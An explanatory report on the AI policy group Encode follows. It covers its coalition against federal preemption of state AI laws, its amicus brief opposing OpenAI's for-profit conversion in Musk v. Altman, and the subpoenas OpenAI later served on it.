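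Defenders of state laws mostly do not dispute Congress's power to regulate a national market. They object to Congress removing state rules before it has written its own, because nobody would regulate the companies in the meantime. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) tried to meet that concern by asking for targeted preemption that would last only while Congress developed a national framework. But the groups in Encode's coalition had little reason to trust that the framework would follow.

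Federal expertise is the best argument for preemption, and it comes from people who share Encode's fear of catastrophic risk. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, and thought critics who rejected it outright had missed the urgency of the problem. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for auditors. The companies choose and pay their auditors, who may therefore compete to be lenient. Federal regulators could license auditors, set minimum standards and forbid conflicts of interest.

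California's law has a similar weakness. According to Bullock, xAI complies by publishing a "barebones" safety plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such plans.

Bullock also warned about what happens if Congress does nothing. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. The government had no law designed for the situation and gave the company no due process. More federal power of this kind would be a poor substitute for the rules either side wants.

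Even so, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good. It would have blocked new state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI might be far more dangerous and the public more willing to regulate it. Bullock proposed narrowing the preemption so that each federal rule replaced only state rules on the same subject. Federal expertise is a good reason to replace state rules in this way, but it is little reason to override a state's child-safety law when the federal bill contains no child-safety rules.

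### How the coalition works

Revanur described the coalition to 80,000 Hours as "extremely strange bedfellows". It includes religious and family-minded conservatives, mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who want to stop AI from copying them, and groups worried about catastrophic risk. Billen runs monthly calls to coordinate the allies, who Revanur said number in the hundreds.

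Encode says on its home page that it "built and still run[s]" this coalition. In the interview, Revanur made the more modest claim that Encode had "contributed" alongside groups such as ARI. Revanur's description is probably more accurate, because Encode led the 2025 letter with three other organisations and some of the most powerful opponents of preemption were elected officials.

Encode relies heavily on its partners' trust. Revanur said that partners who have fought alongside Encode several times are more willing to call and ask about a line they dislike than to oppose a whole bill. Encode also limits what it will support. When a partner asks it to back a child-safety bill, Calvin, the general counsel, checks the bill for threats to free speech. Without such limits, Encode could end up supporting whatever its most popular allies wanted.

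Qureshi, the interviewer, asked whether such a mixed group would be pushed towards the few things everyone could accept. Revanur admitted it is "a lot easier to rally people" against a common enemy than behind a shared proposal. All the members can oppose a law that wipes out state protections, but an actor and a catastrophic-risk lobbyist may want different things from a federal law.

In December 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a single federal rulebook, promising that it would protect children, creators, conservatives and communities (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Several of those groups overlap with the coalition's membership, so a bill that satisfied them but did little about catastrophic risk could divide the coalition and leave Encode with far fewer allies.

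Bullock expected most of the AI safety community, and some child-safety advocates, to support or tolerate a law that replaced state frontier rules with strong federal ones and left other state laws alone. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that, and ARI asked for changes rather than rejecting it. This suggests that parts of the coalition can negotiate over a federal law. But the coalition has not yet united behind one, so its work so far has almost entirely been blocking federal proposals.

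### State laws as leverage

Revanur argues that blocking preemption preserves leverage for a better federal law, because companies that want one national rule then need Congress to act. Revanur also argued that without the state laws, Congress could have concluded that AI safety had no political momentum and passed something weak or entirely voluntary.

Qureshi objected that SB 53 might have set a low bar. The law lacks the outside audits, shutdown requirements and limits on deployment that supporters had sought in SB 1047, and other legislatures could copy the weaker version. Revanur pointed out that Illinois later required audits. Once one governor has signed a safety law and received credit for it, legislators elsewhere find it easier to go further. OpenAI, which had subpoenaed Encode during the SB 53 negotiations, backed the Illinois bill.

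The June draft partly supports both sides. Bullock found that parts of its transparency section came almost word for word from SB 53, so California's compromise did become a federal template. But it did not set a limit on federal rules, because the draft added audits and rulemaking powers that California lacks. State laws were only one cause of this. Trahan said the motive for supporting the bill had been the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

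Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that overriding state laws will require a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved. If the coalition uses its leverage to demand more than the other side will accept, the country keeps its state laws but goes without the federal regulator that Encode also wants.

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

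No federal statute overrides state AI laws as a group. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The executive order remains a source of pressure. In July, the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center disputes the agency's authority to do this.

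On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption, under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but states could keep or pass more protective ones. The proposal's chances in the House improve when Democrats take control in January, and it would give Encode much of what Revanur asked for. But it would give companies less of the uniformity they want, so Republicans would have less reason to support it. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

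The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is a nearer risk. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Broadband Breakfast left the bill out of its account of preemption efforts at the end of November, which suggests that it was not a leading vehicle for preemption. This is limited reassurance for Encode, because Scalise's 2025 attempt also began after both chambers had passed versions without preemption.

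## Why did Encode intervene in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and what followed?

In December 2024, Encode asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to stop OpenAI from removing its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. Congress had passed no law regulating frontier AI companies, but Encode argued that OpenAI's parent, as a legal charity, was already bound to put safety ahead of profit. The judge refused to block the plan. OpenAI later dropped it, probably more because of two state attorneys general than because of Encode. In August 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed Encode.

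### OpenAI's structure and Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it more than $44 million. He fell out with his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2017 over who would control OpenAI and how it would raise money, and left soon afterwards. Microsoft and other backers wanted to invest billions of dollars for a return rather than donate them, as Fortune (2025) explained, so OpenAI created a for-profit arm in which they could invest.

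In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled its for-profit arm. OpenAI capped investors' profits, and the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to pursue its mission of safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. On 26 December OpenAI published a plan to transfer control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests.

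Musk had sued in August 2024, in a case called Musk v. Altman. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking his donations on a false promise to run OpenAI as a charity. He then asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains one side until the trial. Musk and his co-plaintiffs, who included his own AI company, xAI, wanted the court to do four things:

- stop OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding rivals;
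- prevent OpenAI and Microsoft from sharing board members;
- block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit enterprise;
- forbid OpenAI to do business with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest.

Encode supported only the request to block the conversion. The first request would have directly helped xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and Encode had no safety reason to support it.

### Encode's arguments

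Encode filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, on 27 December, the day after OpenAI published its plan. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief. She later rejected one from former OpenAI employees because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

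Courts consider the public interest when an injunction would affect people outside the case, so Encode began by arguing that AI safety is in the public interest. Altman had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Encode added that the court did not need to believe AI could cause extinction, since the public already faced biased algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs. It also cited a 2023 Pew survey in which 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The survey is evidence that people worry about AI, but it did not cover who should control OpenAI.

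Encode's main legal argument concerned directors' duties to the public. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the people who run a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals". Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, and under the statute they owe no duty to members of the public on account of that benefit. Encode concluded that OpenAI's duty to humanity "would evaporate". This is slightly overstated, because the directors would still have to consider the public benefit. But they could lawfully give up some safety for profit, which a charity's directors could not easily justify.

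Encode then turned to two specific safeguards. The first was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. Encode asked how a company that has to seek a return for investors could legally do this, but did not show that it couldn't. A public benefit corporation might defend the decision as part of its stated purpose. The second safeguard was the nonprofit board's power to cancel all investors' equity if safety required it, which Altman had mentioned in a 2022 text message. Encode's argument was stronger here, since a nonprofit that gave up control would clearly lose that power.

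Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI is a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. OpenAI had told investors that money might have little role in a world with AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would be built only once. If both predictions are right, no sum could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control. The argument depends on taking these predictions literally. Someone who expects several companies to develop AGI gradually could reasonably put a price on controlling one of them.

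Encode's press release quoted two prominent AI scientists who backed the brief. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, objected to OpenAI taking the tax benefits of a charity and then discarding its promises when they became inconvenient. Stuart Russell, who had signed Encode's *AI 2030*, said the board would be giving up "its own reason for existing".

### OpenAI's case for restructuring

OpenAI's case was mostly about money. Training frontier models is very expensive, and investors who can fund it want ordinary shares with no cap on profits. A nonprofit in full control of a company that has fallen behind would have little influence over AGI development. OpenAI has also argued that a nonprofit with a large stake in a successful company can do more good, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

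This is a serious argument for letting investors earn more, but a weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control. A richer charity without control could fund a lot of good work, but it could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

OpenAI also questioned Musk's motives. Its lawyers had evidence that he had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered about $97.4 billion for its assets. These facts hurt Musk's credibility, but they don't refute Encode's argument about directors' duties.

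### The March 2025 ruling

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four requests on 4 March 2025 in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A party seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it is likely to win at trial, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

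Musk's request to block the conversion depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use them for a particular charitable purpose. He had no contract or gift agreement, only emails and social media posts. In a September 2017 exchange, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction, and called Musk's chance of winning on this point "a toss-up".

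Her comments on the public interest were more encouraging for Encode, but conditional. She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing its breach would be in the public interest. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and offered to hold a trial on the issue that autumn. Joseph Grundfest, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took her to mean that there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan but that she needed more evidence.

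The order does not mention Encode. The judge based her comments on OpenAI's incorporation papers, which forbid private gain, and on the tax deductions its donors received. She did not discuss catastrophic risk or the promise to help a safer rival. Encode's brief may still have influenced her, but her reasoning would make sense without it.

### The attorneys general and the revised plan

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, which gave them a power over OpenAI that Encode lacked. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, filed her own amicus brief in Musk's case. She took no position on the injunction but said she was reviewing OpenAI's plan and would go to court herself if necessary.

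Encode continued to oppose the restructuring outside court. It took part in Not For Private Gain, a campaign of open letters against the restructuring, according to Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who worked on the campaign. The AI blogger Zvi reproduced Page's account in *OpenAI #15*. Page also linked Encode to an open letter asking OpenAI to be more transparent about its plans. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the Midas Project, a one-person watchdog, organised that letter and that more than 10,000 people signed it.

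By July 2025 OpenAI had abandoned its original plan, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). It still wanted to restructure, but with the nonprofit remaining in control. On 28 October the attorneys general of Delaware and California announced that they would not oppose the new version. The first proposal would have removed the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed the agreement because it "ensures a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests remains in control". California obtained promises that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in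 the state, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025).

Encode therefore got much of what it had asked the court for, though not through the court. The new structure also weakens OpenAI's earlier argument, because the company restructured without ending the nonprofit's control. How much that control protects the public depends on whether the nonprofit's directors would overrule the company when safety and profit conflict. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that both attorneys general acknowledged concerns about the board's independence and conflicts of interest, and attached oversight conditions to their approval.

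Encode probably deserves only a small share of the credit. Jennings began her review before Encode filed its brief, and more than a year before the October announcement. Many others opposed the plan, including the San Francisco Foundation, former OpenAI staff and Musk himself. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was "among a chorus of voices", which seems right. Encode did speak up early, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later complained that it was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk.

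### How Musk's case ended

In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss the case and sent it to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). On 18 May, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year deadline, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was unanimous but only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge accepted it and dismissed the claims.

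The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust, so the verdict is not evidence for or against Encode's arguments. Musk said he would appeal. The judge warned that an appeal might be difficult because when the deadline expired was a question of fact, the Miami Herald reported. For now, the legal limits on OpenAI's new structure come mainly from its agreements with the two attorneys general.

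### The subpoenas

One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI while Calvin was having dinner at home with his wife. The subpoena demanded documents, and OpenAI's lawyers sent another to Encode. California's legislature was then debating SB 53, and Calvin kept quiet about the details until the governor had signed the bill. On 10 October he published them on X and accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

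Kwon replied the same day and posted the nine requests for documents. Most concerned possible ties to Musk, to Meta and its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or to the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders. In three much broader requests, OpenAI sought the name of every Encode funder, with dates and amounts; all documents about its own governance; and all documents about SB 53.

Kwon said OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor. He argued that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and that because Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, OpenAI wanted to know whether a rival was behind it. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers usually start with broad wording and negotiate it down. He also denied that the SB 53 request was about opposing the bill, saying OpenAI had only offered comments to align the bill with other standards. According to Kwon, the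 process server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

Encode denied any connection to Musk. Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund the group and that "we've never spoken to him". *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) covered both sides and reported Calvin's statement that Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin also disputed Kwon's account of SB 53. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements.

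OpenAI had a legitimate interest in Musk's role. It had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment, and Page, although a critic of the company, accepted that OpenAI could seek relevant evidence from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded. Encode stated in its brief that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had paid for it. This did not fully answer Kwon's question, because it did not cover Encode's general funding.

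But the request for everything about SB 53 is hard to defend on those grounds, because OpenAI could have asked only about Musk's involvement in the bill. Treating the request as an opening bid explains the word "all", but not why OpenAI asked about a state bill unrelated to Musk's donations. OpenAI also subpoenaed groups that had filed nothing in the case, including The Midas Project. Kwon said these groups had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring and might have had his backing. Field found that at least seven nonprofits had reported subpoenas by late October.

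It is harder to establish whether OpenAI's leaders meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. Either way, the demands burdened small groups. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that they would be "chilling" and expensive to answer. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the group had also worried about OpenAI obtaining its private conversations with legislators.

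The magistrate judge handling evidence in the Musk case became impatient with OpenAI. In August he said that, "having seen the scope" of OpenAI's requests, the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to allow inquiries into Musk's takeover bid. On 29 August he blocked further inquiries into the bid and Meta's role in it for the time being, as Koenig reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). The dispute over Encode's subpoena seems to have ended without a ruling. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection, and Kwon said in October that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

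### Relations with OpenAI since

Encode mixed praise with its public criticism of OpenAI from the start. In his thread, Calvin called some of the company's safety research "worthy of genuine praise". Revanur said that Encode respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. In a statement on X, Revanur also accepted that it was "reasonable for OpenAI to have concerns about collusion" and described the company as "criticized disproportionately".

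Qureshi, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, thought this looked like an attempt to appease OpenAI. Revanur answered that the statement had also said the company's conduct fell well below the standard it should meet. But Encode would keep meeting OpenAI's lobbyists in Sacramento, Springfield, Albany and Washington, and needed to be able to work with them. This was a sensible calculation for a small lobby, but it also gives Encode a reason to soften its public criticism of OpenAI.

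Revanur said that relations had since improved "quite a bit" and most remembered the support from OpenAI's own employees. At least one senior employee, head of mission alignment Joshua Achiam, spoke out, writing on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit bill is better evidence of a change than friendly statements from either side. Revanur explained it by pointing to pressure from OpenAI's researchers and outside groups, and to a growing sense inside the company that fighting all regulation was not working. She did not claim that Encode had caused it.
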